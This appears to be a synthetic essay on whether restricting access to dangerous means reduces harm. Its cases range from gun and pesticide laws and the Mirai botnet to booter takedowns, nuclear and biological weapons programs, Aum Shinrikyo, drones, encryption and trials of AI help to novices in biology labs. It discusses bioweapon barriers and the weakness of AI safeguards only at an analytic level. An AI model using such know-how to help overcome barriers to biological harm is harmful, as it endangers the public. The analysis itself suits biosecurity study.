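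Some evidence does suggest that gun laws reduce homicides. The fifth and final planned edition of RAND's review of gun policy research (RAND, 2026) covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. RAND is now more confident that requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce total homicides as well as gun homicides. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) summarizes the edition's ratings of the evidence, the highest of which is "supportive". There is supportive evidence that safe storage laws reduce firearm suicides and homicides among young people. There is moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides, but only limited evidence that they reduce total suicides.

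That drop from "moderate" to "limited" is common in this literature. It may mean that some people switch to other methods, or only that a real effect is harder to detect among all suicides than among firearm suicides, because deaths the law could not have affected add noise.

Canada is the clearest case where substitution may have canceled the effect of a restriction. *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada* (Langmann, 2020) found no overall reduction in male suicide from laws passed in 1991, 1994 and 2001. Among men aged 45 to 59, firearm suicides fell after the first two laws, but suicides by another means rose by nearly as much, and the total changed by less than 1%. *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"* lists earlier Canadian studies, several of which, but not all, also found that men switched means. For Langmann's 45- to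 59-year-old men, s × r was close to 1, compared with about half that for Sri Lankans and less still in Schell and colleagues' American data.

### Published attack code

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Mirai was a program that took over poorly secured devices, such as cameras and routers, and used them together for these attacks. In September 2016 somebody used it against the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, in what was reportedly the largest such attack until then. On September 30 one of Mirai's authors posted the source code on a hacker forum. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) says this person apparently feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Three weeks later a network of devices infected with Mirai launched an even larger attack on Dyn, an internet infrastructure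 company, and disrupted Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix. Other people made their own versions of the code, and those copies remained after the original authors were arrested.

The sequence suggests, but doesn't prove, that publication made large attacks more common. Mirai attacks were already breaking records when only its three creators had the code, and they might have gone on to launch bigger ones. But after publication, arresting those three people clearly could no longer end the problem.

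The WannaCry attack of 2017 used a more advanced tool. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack software stolen from the US National Security Agency. In May, somebody combined one of the stolen tools with a program that locks files for ransom. The resulting program spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so the victims were mostly organizations that hadn't installed it or ran systems too old to receive it. In the 100-flaw model, WannaCry is a failure to fix a flaw that defenders had already found.

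WannaCry also shows why it is hard to say whether disclosing a flaw increases attacks. The software maker's patch and the leaked attack code came out a month apart, and both disclosed the flaw. The patch protected everyone who installed it, but it also revealed roughly where the flaw was. An attacker with only the patch would still have had to write the exploit, which a government could probably have done and most criminals could not. The leaked code removed the need for most of that skill, and far more computers would have been open to attack if there had been no patch.

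### Police action against attack services

"Booter" services sell denial-of-service attacks through a website for about $10 to $20 a month, so their customers don't need the skill it takes to run code like Mirai. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes customers who use them to disrupt online school exams or knock opponents out of games. Police in several countries have repeatedly shut booters down, and each shutdown is a small natural experiment in what happens when attacks become harder to buy.

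Collier and colleagues measured the results using five years of attack records from decoy servers and the running totals that booters displayed to impress customers. The two sets of attack counts agreed moderately well and dropped at the same times. Publicity about court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. Broader disruptions reduced them for longer. In October 2016 the forum where most booters advertised closed its section for them, and attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 web addresses and arrested three operators, which cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

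The forum closed its booter section four weeks after somebody posted the Mirai code there. For a few months, the kinds of attacks that the decoy servers could detect declined, even though powerful attack code was free to download. Mirai attacks work differently and don't appear in those data, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that free code didn't replace websites selling attacks for most customers.

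Vu and colleagues studied a much larger operation. In December 2022 police seized the web addresses of 48 leading booters, about half of those in business. Of these, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back under slightly different names, after a median of one day, but their visits stayed 80 to 90% below what the original sites had received. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40% and recovered within about six weeks. When police seized 13 more addresses the following May, every affected booter came back within days, and there was no clear effect on attacks. The first drop may overstate what the police achieved, because attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four data sets show a significant decline in December 2021, when there was no such operation.

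Visits collapsed, but attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns drive out people with only a weak interest and leave a smaller, more committed group, while new booters attract customers. In terms of the formula, most customers may have quit, but those who stayed or arrived later made as many attacks as before. The takedowns would therefore look successful if judged by the number of users, but not by the number of attacks. Vu and colleagues would still regard it as a gain if such attacks became a problem of skilled individuals instead of a mass market.

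For about six months from December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning young people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, less than seizing websites. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

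### Impulsive and planned acts

People who act on impulse should be less likely to switch to another means, because the impulse may pass before they find one. Someone who has planned for months has time and reason to look for alternatives. Much of the evidence fits this. Knipe and colleagues write that most self-poisoning in Asia is impulsive, and about half or more of the benefit of Sri Lanka's bans remained after some people switched to other methods. In the United States, laws that delay or block gun purchases were associated with fewer suicides but not clearly with fewer gun homicides, many of which arise from continuing disputes between armed groups. Waiting periods still let people own guns, so if they work, they do so by delaying the purchase until a crisis has passed. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that periods of only two to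 seven days have been the most effective.

The fit is imperfect. Death records don't include how long anyone planned, so researchers infer impulsiveness from the kind of act. The Canadian men who switched may have been more determined than the Sri Lankans, or they may just have had a ready alternative. In the formula, planning raises s, the share of people who switch, but r depends on what they can switch to.

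Some AI misuse resembles the impulsive cases. A student who wants to make a fake sexual image of a classmate, or knock a rival offline tonight, probably won't spend a week learning to run an open-weight model. If the popular services refuse, many such people will give up, even though a determined person could get around the refusal. The closest match is the booter customers, most of whom didn't put in much effort. Vu and colleagues found that three quarters of the internet addresses that visited seized booters tried only one, and that only about 2% of visits came through services that hide a user's location.

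Fraudsters and ransomware groups are more like the booter operators, who earn a living from attacks and were back online within a day or two. They will move to another AI model if one blocks them, and if the other model is about as good, r is close to 1. Restricting one supplier then has little lasting effect. Sri Lanka's bans worked in part because they applied to every importer at once, while each police operation left dozens of rival booters in business. With an open-weight model, as with the Mirai code, there is no account or website to close.

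An engineered plague would take the most planning of all, so almost everyone who seriously wanted to cause one might look for another way to kill if they couldn't. Restricting the means could still prevent nearly all the harm. If a release would kill 10,000 people on average and the attacker's next best method would kill ten, r is 0.001, and the restriction prevents 99.9% of the deaths even if every attacker switches. The Boston study found a much smaller version of this effect between bullet sizes. This holds only if the alternative is less deadly. An attacker who can switch to another AI model that gives the same help loses only a little time.

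## Case histories of weapons, drones and encryption

Researchers could compare Sri Lanka's suicides before and after each pesticide ban. Nuclear weapons never became common, so nobody can measure the effect of wide access to them in the same way. Most of the evidence on the most destructive technologies comes from the history of the people and governments that tried to get them. That history has no comparison group, so several explanations usually fit the same facts.

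### Why only nine countries have nuclear weapons

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy, in *The President's News Conference* (1963), told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. This was more a warning than a forecast, as he was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. He got a partial ban that summer. In January 2026 nine countries had nuclear weapons, with about 12,187 warheads between them, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). The number of nuclear powers stayed far below what Kennedy and many others had feared.

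Secrecy does little to explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information, and they produced a credible design. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes this "Nth Country Experiment" as a test of whether a small nation could do the same.

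A bomb design is useless without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The difficulty of getting either has so far stopped private groups, none of which has built a nuclear weapon as far as anyone knows, but it has become less of an obstacle for governments. The nuclear engineer Scott Kemp studied 21 programs to build gas centrifuges, the machines that most would-be nuclear states have used to enrich uranium. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. If it had been the main obstacle for governments, the number of nuclear states should then have risen quickly. After India's test in 1974, the CIA thought that ten more countries had both the means and a reason to build nuclear weapons. According to an essay on the history site Bunk, only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa did so, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads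 in 1989.

There is good evidence that most governments didn't want the bomb enough to build it. Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons program, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons. So 14 countries explored a program but never launched one. Kemp notes that Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but didn't go on to build weapons. He thinks most governments prefer good economic and security ties with countries that oppose the spread of the bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* likewise concludes that the vast majority weighed the costs and benefits and decided against it. A few governments wanted the bomb but failed to build it. Kemp says that Libya, and possibly Iraq, couldn't run a research program well enough.

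It is hard to tell how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that dozens of countries have the money and expertise to build a bomb. Nearly all of them belong to the treaty, but a government that doesn't want a bomb gives up little by signing. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left.

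These explanations also depend on each other. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a nuclear energy program makes it easier to build a bomb, but also makes other countries more likely to notice a secret weapons program and gives the government more to lose from sanctions. Most of this pressure came from people who feared the spread of nuclear weapons, so their fear may have helped limit it. On this account, scarce material holds governments back mainly because it makes a weapons program slow and visible, which gives others time to dissuade them.

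That pressure could weaken. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference deadlocked over Iran, the third in a row to fail over a regional dispute, as Goodman reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026). By October Iran was under attack by the United States and deciding whether to stay in the treaty, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026).

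### Knowledge that people can't write down

People can copy explicit knowledge, such as a diagram, and send it to strangers, but they can't do this with tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing nuclear weapons depends so much on tacit knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability to do it. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, later designers would have to reinvent much of what their predecessors knew.

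*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by the same two sociologists, gives some of the evidence. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In June 1945 the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain's copy also took longer than the American bomb had, even though British scientists had worked on the original.

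The Soviet case is less clear than it looks, because the country also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war. The need for tacit knowledge delayed both countries by years but did not stop either. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nothing they found rules out people building a crude device if they are willing to take short cuts.

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks tacit knowledge matters even more in biology. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that a nuclear program has to overcome shortages of both material and know-how. For biological weapons, know-how is the main barrier, since the equipment has many ordinary uses and anyone can buy it. Living organisms also behave unpredictably, and experience with one doesn't carry over well to another, so a group that switches agents after a failure has to start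 learning again.

She interviewed veterans of the American and Soviet programs. The Americans began with no weapons experience but recruited from the best universities, and they told her it took about two decades to feel they knew enough. The Soviet institute Vector took about five years. Experienced weapons scientists from another institute trained its staff, which included leading virologists. The programs differed in many ways, but the comparison suggests that a good teacher can save years. In trials, researchers give novices an AI assistant in a real laboratory to test whether software can provide some of this teaching.

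Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon. He said it would be easy. Then she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else they would need to know. By the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. Anyone who surveys experts about this risk could therefore get quite different answers depending on how they ask.

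*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) adds that management matters as much as information. People pass on tacit knowledge by working together, but a secret program has to limit who works with whom. By its count, only the United States and the Soviet Union ever succeeded in developing biological weapons, and even their success was limited. However, some governments ended their programs for political reasons, so not every program that ended early was a technical failure.

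### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented private weapons programs are those of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that it should hasten the apocalypse. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed these programs in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) from interviews and correspondence with former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, summarizes its findings and adds his own in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, two dozen properties and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on weapons. The head of its biological program had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician. The cult also bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium for a nuclear bomb.

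Between 1990 and 1993, the cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly released what it hoped were deadly biological agents in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, no one fell ill, including members who exposed themselves by accident. Its chemical program produced the nerve agent sarin, which killed 20 people and injured thousands in attacks in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted mass death, but Tucker (2016) judges in *Toxic Terror* that the subway attack probably killed fewer people than an ordinary bombing would have.

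Danzig attributes the difference between the two programs to the kind of knowledge each needed. He argues that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes a feel that comes only from practice. The cult's biologist had trained on viruses but was working with bacteria. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report posted by Danzig's think tank, CNAS, describes other problems that had little to do with science. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Although the police were remarkably lax, the cult shelved its programs several times because it feared a raid. Neighbors once complained about a foul smell from a cult building, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

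Bleek thinks the cult's biological program had so many problems that solving any one of them wouldn't have been enough. Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain model predicts the same thing, because a group that is weak at every step gains little from help with one. A knowledgeable adviser might have fixed the technical mistakes, but not the flattery or the fear of the police.

Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek is more cautious, because the cult made many mistakes that a more careful group might avoid, and it kept trying after every failure. He also warns against generalizing from one very odd case. The only other known private attempt to make and spread anthrax, or any other biological weapon meant to be inhaled, was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that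 a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent them, but he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, one trained insider succeeded where a rich cult with thousands of members had failed. Two cases prove little, but they fit the view that biological know-how is harder to get than money or helpers.

### Cheap drones

Small drones need no such training. In 2016 and 2017 the Islamic State group used store-bought drones to drop explosives on Iraqi troops around Mosul. Rebels in Myanmar and drug cartels in Mexico have since used similar ones. Before such drones, bombing from the air was mostly limited to governments. Restricting sales at the manufacturer didn't help much either. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine in 2022, but both armies kept buying its products through resellers.

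Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, concluded that current drones don't give attackers an advantage over a country with modern air defenses. Many people believe that drones make attacking easier than defending because they are small, slow and low-flying, and so escape detection. Calcara and colleagues checked each reason against research on radar engineering. Small size shortens the range of detection only a little. Radars ignore slow objects, but operators can change that setting. Flying low works less well against radars on masts, hills or aircraft. They also found that people who predict an advantage for attackers from future drones usually forget that defenses will improve too.

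The test covers only armed drones with a takeoff weight above 600 kilograms. It excludes small drones because their short range and light loads limit what they can do. The war in Ukraine has since made that omission important. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that the price of one American Javelin anti-tank missile buys more than 130 small attack drones. Even if only one in ten hits its target, that makes 13 hits. Ukraine can afford to build four million drones a year, and small drones reportedly account for half of Russia's T-90 tank losses.

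Davis uses a model that the naval researcher Wayne Hughes developed for missile attacks. In its simplest form,

targets destroyed = (accurate shots − shots intercepted) ÷ hits needed per target

Suppose a column of vehicles can intercept 20 drones, and destroying a vehicle takes two hits. Twenty accurate drones destroy nothing, 30 destroy five vehicles and 60 destroy 20. Once the attacker has used up the defense, every additional pair of drones destroys another vehicle, so the low price of drones matters a great deal. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the same problem for a ship under missile attack.

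An army has to gather its forces both to take ground and to hold it, and drones make any large gathering vulnerable on either side, so Davis doesn't conclude that drones favor attackers. Calcara and colleagues may therefore be right about large drones and modern air defenses even though small drones have transformed the war.

Neither result shows whether drones have increased total harm. They helped an invaded country hold off a larger army, and some of the soldiers they killed would otherwise have died from artillery. Outside war and organized crime, drones have done far less damage. Hundreds of thousands of Americans own one, but hardly any have used it as a weapon.

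### Encryption and the export controls of the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could generally export software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible 40-bit keys. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to find one in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost none for the user, so encryption favors the defender more heavily than all but a few technologies. At Goldberg's speed, trying the same share of 128-bit keys would take more than 10²³ years.

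US export controls on encryption failed because the knowledge was public and copies were free. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP, and copies soon left the country. The government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters exported a later version as printed books, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into software. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

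The controls weakened ordinary people's security more than criminals'. A careful criminal could download PGP, but most people used whatever came with their web browser, and outside the United States that was often the 40-bit version. The harm continued after the controls ended. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could make many websites fall back on export-grade encryption that programmers had never removed.

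Encryption protects most web traffic, including passwords and payments. In 2024, after hackers linked to China broke into American telephone companies, US officials advised people to use encrypted messaging, which the FBI had long criticized for hiding evidence. Criminals do use encrypted phones, and ransomware gangs use encryption to lock their victims' files. But police can sometimes get around encryption. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, a phone service popular with drug traffickers, and the messages led to thousands of arrests.

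Nobody has measured whether encryption prevents more crime than it conceals. In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council judged that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages, and the growth of online banking and commerce since then has made that judgment look better. But the judgment depends on the underlying mathematics remaining sound, and in 2026 AI companies found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use.

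### Which comparisons with AI hold up

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological weapons | Small drones | Encryption | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Very high | Varies widely | Hundreds of dollars | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, though running it costs money |
| Choke points | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Some ingredients and DNA suppliers | Weak, because buyers find resellers | None after publication | Advanced chips and leading developers; few for open-weight models |
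| Skill needed | Large expert teams | High, and largely tacit in biology | Little | Almost none | Little to use it; for harm, it depends on the field |
| Share of lawful users | A few governments | None for weapons, nearly all for the underlying science | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Usefulness to defenders | Deterrence | None from the weapons, great from the science | High in war | Very high | High in software, uncertain in biology |
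| Can anyone undo a release? | Partly, by dismantling weapons | Partly, by destroying stocks | No | No | Yes for a company's online service, no for open-weight models |

Of these cases, encryption spreads most like an open-weight model. Copies are free, most users are lawful and nobody can recall what people have already downloaded. A rule that only stops companies from exporting such a model would probably fail, as the rules on PGP did. The comparison doesn't show that AI will also favor defenders, because encryption mostly protects whoever uses it, while an AI model can also help its user attack somebody else. Each extra bit of key length also multiplies an attacker's work, and AI gives defenders no similar advantage in most fields.

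The nuclear comparison works best for the chips that companies use to train leading models. Like enriched uranium, they come from a few suppliers, and the buildings that house them are hard to hide. But the computing needed for a given AI capability shrinks from year to year, as Pilz and colleagues showed, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't change much. Controlling chips can therefore delay a capability's spread but can't prevent it indefinitely.

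The restraint of governments is an even weaker guide to how individuals would behave. About 95% of governments have no nuclear weapons. If ten million people could each have such a weapon and 95% of them declined, half a million would still have one. Governments also have territory and trade to lose, and other governments usually know where to find them.

A lack of tacit knowledge should still limit people who need AI's help with physical work, but it limits them less in software, where an AI agent can do the work itself. Engineering can also remove the need for physical skill, as it has with drones. Flying a model helicopter takes long practice, but a modern drone steadies itself because engineers turned much of the pilot's skill into software. Nobody has done this for a whole biology laboratory. If cheap machines ever could do the laboratory work, Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological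 weapons would be a poor guide to what later groups could achieve.

All these cases are famous, and people who choose only from famous cases can reach almost any conclusion. Suppose 100 dual-use technologies spread and five lead to disaster. Historians write about those five and about five others for which experts wrongly predicted disaster. A reader who knows only these ten would think that half of such technologies lead to disaster, when the true figure is 5%. Someone who quotes only the false alarms would conclude that none do.

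Cheap laser pointers let anyone dazzle a pilot. Reports of this to American aviation authorities rose from about 2,800 in 2010 to more than 13,000 in 2023, partly because reporting improved. Misuse has become common but hasn't brought down an airliner. Makers of color copiers built in software that blocks the copying of many banknotes. This stops most casual counterfeiters, though not professionals.

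Secrecy also distorts the record. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then ran the largest program in history to develop them, and other governments knew little about it until scientists defected. Private groups that tried to make such weapons and gave up leave even less evidence. Good luck can also be mistaken for safety. If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 1% every year since 1945, the world would have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one.

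## Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

The weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed needed years to learn their work, and an experienced colleague could shorten that time. An AI model might provide some of the same help. Researchers have tested this by giving some volunteers AI and others only the internet, then having both groups write plans, answer exam questions or carry out harmless laboratory tasks. AI has helped novices a great deal with exam questions and much less in the laboratory.

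### Early trials of planning

Two trials from January 2024 tested only planning. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND had 36 people plan a biological attack in small teams, and experts judged how workable the plans were. Teams with one AI model scored slightly lower than teams with only the internet, and teams with another scored slightly higher, but neither difference was distinguishable from chance. The teams used the public versions of the models, which often refused to answer, so the trial measured the models and their safeguards together.

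OpenAI's trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Some used GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the experts among them had a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. With GPT-4, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but these differences could also have been due to chance. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old, though people still debate OpenAI's tentative finding that experts gain more than beginners.

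### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest laboratory trial. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. A statistician randomly split them into a group of 77 who could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a group of 76 who could use only the internet, with AI search summaries blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

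Everyone had up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals to reach but no instructor and no written procedures. The tasks used low-risk materials and resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. These are the shares of each group that succeeded, with figures for the single tasks from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

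| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Active Site chose the last row as its main measure before the trial began. That row represents five people without AI and four with it, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result.

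Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and outside experts had also predicted a larger effect than the trial found. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing all three tasks, nine or ten people with AI would have succeeded instead of about five, and a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only 36% of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, it would have found one 73% of the time. The result is therefore fair evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

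After low success rates weakened its planned analysis, Active Site combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the range was 0.69 to 2.35. These estimates deserve somewhat less trust because Active Site had not planned this analysis. Even the upper limit of 2.62 is far below the elevenfold increase in laboratory ability that Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, assumed in his scenario of AI coaching.

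The AI group did get further. Active Site divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with AI also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner on average. Some of them might have finished the other tasks if they'd had more time, though the trial can't show how many.

The few who succeeded at one hard task were also more likely to succeed at another. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus, so anyone who succeeded at both the DNA and virus tasks had completed all the core tasks. If success at those two tasks had been unrelated, only 2 to 3% of each group would have completed both, but 5 to 7% did. The risk chain model treats steps as independent, so it gives novices almost no chance of completing a long chain. If some novices are much more capable than others, more of them will complete it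 than the model predicts.

Participants with AI sent it an average of 23 messages a day. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and heavier use of AI didn't predict success at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. The success rates therefore don't show how many novices could make a virus on their own. The trial also didn't test whether AI could help people obtain a laboratory and materials.

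An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a similar result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten novices attempted a routine genetic engineering task. Those with AI did somewhat better, but ten people are too few to rule out chance, and wrong answers from the AI delayed some of those who used it.

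### Larger gains on computer tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much bigger effect with models from the same period. The researchers, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Accuracy was about 5% for novices without AI and just over 17% for those with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure appears to be a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one).

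On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison doesn't show that AI makes expertise worthless. The sample was also small. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 with programming experience did the longer coding tasks.

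AI alone often did better than a novice using it. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% by themselves, while novices with access to them scored 25%. Most participants tried to check the AI's answers, but those who deferred to it more often tended to score higher. Models have improved since then. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 57% on the virology test by itself.

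AI made no clear difference on one set of long virology problems, where participants averaged 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the most important scientific paper for those problems, and they suspect that this left participants with mostly reading to do instead of searching. If so, much of AI's value to novices comes from finding the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this exception is hard to interpret.

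About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards barely hindered them. That may be true of the 2025 models the participants used, but some participants may have been refused without mentioning it.

The physical work is one likely reason for the difference between these results and Active Site's. Another is that in an exam, somebody has already worked out what to ask. A novice can give the AI the exam's precise, technical question and copy the answer. In a laboratory, they have to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether the reply makes sense. Exam scores are also becoming less useful for comparing models. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many test questions no longer provide useful information, although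 models have recently improved most on difficult questions that may be relevant to real risks.

### Wrong advice in the laboratory

Some of Active Site's participants failed before their hands-on skill mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026 by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, analyzed the trial's AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants first had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer.

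Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 12 assembled the DNA correctly. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. A lack of hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle because the original paper counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, but many of those 56 had also requested wrong ones.

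So up to 41% of novices may have been able to do the hands-on step, compared with 21% on the original count. The true share could be below 41%, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Bad advice may explain why AI gave no advantage, but it can't be the only reason the task was hard, because people without AI did about as well overall as people with it.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. As a rough estimate, if better advice had put all 60 people on the right path and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the people without AI. Even this optimistic estimate is less than double the rate without AI, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. But it leaves out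 any help newer models might give with the other two tasks or with mistakes in lab work.

Only a new trial could show how much difference the better models make. Active Site has committed to repeating its study, but nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models as of early December 2026. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that helped set up the first trial, reports that the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. This is a serious problem because a trial that long can only test models that are out of date by the time it ends. METR thinks later trials could be faster, and considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

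### Whether practical skill will remain a barrier

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio make the strongest recent case against relying on tacit knowledge. They object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. People can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Learning to follow a long procedure reliably, or to recognize common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to unfamiliar conditions, or to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented, can take years.

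In their view, the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic skills that many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and some teenagers do genetic engineering at home. The Active Site trial partly supports this view. Its organizers expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the novices without AI managed it. But participants did much worse on the other two core tasks, and fewer than 10% in either group completed all three.

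The argument also suggests that help for novices matters less than it seems to. If hundreds of thousands of people can already do the basic work, helping a few more people do it adds little, and something else must have been preventing attacks. Hardly any of these people may want to cause a plague, or they may lack the expert judgment that Jia and colleagues agree is hard to acquire. AI would be most dangerous if it supplied that judgment to people who already have the laboratory skills and the wish to do harm.

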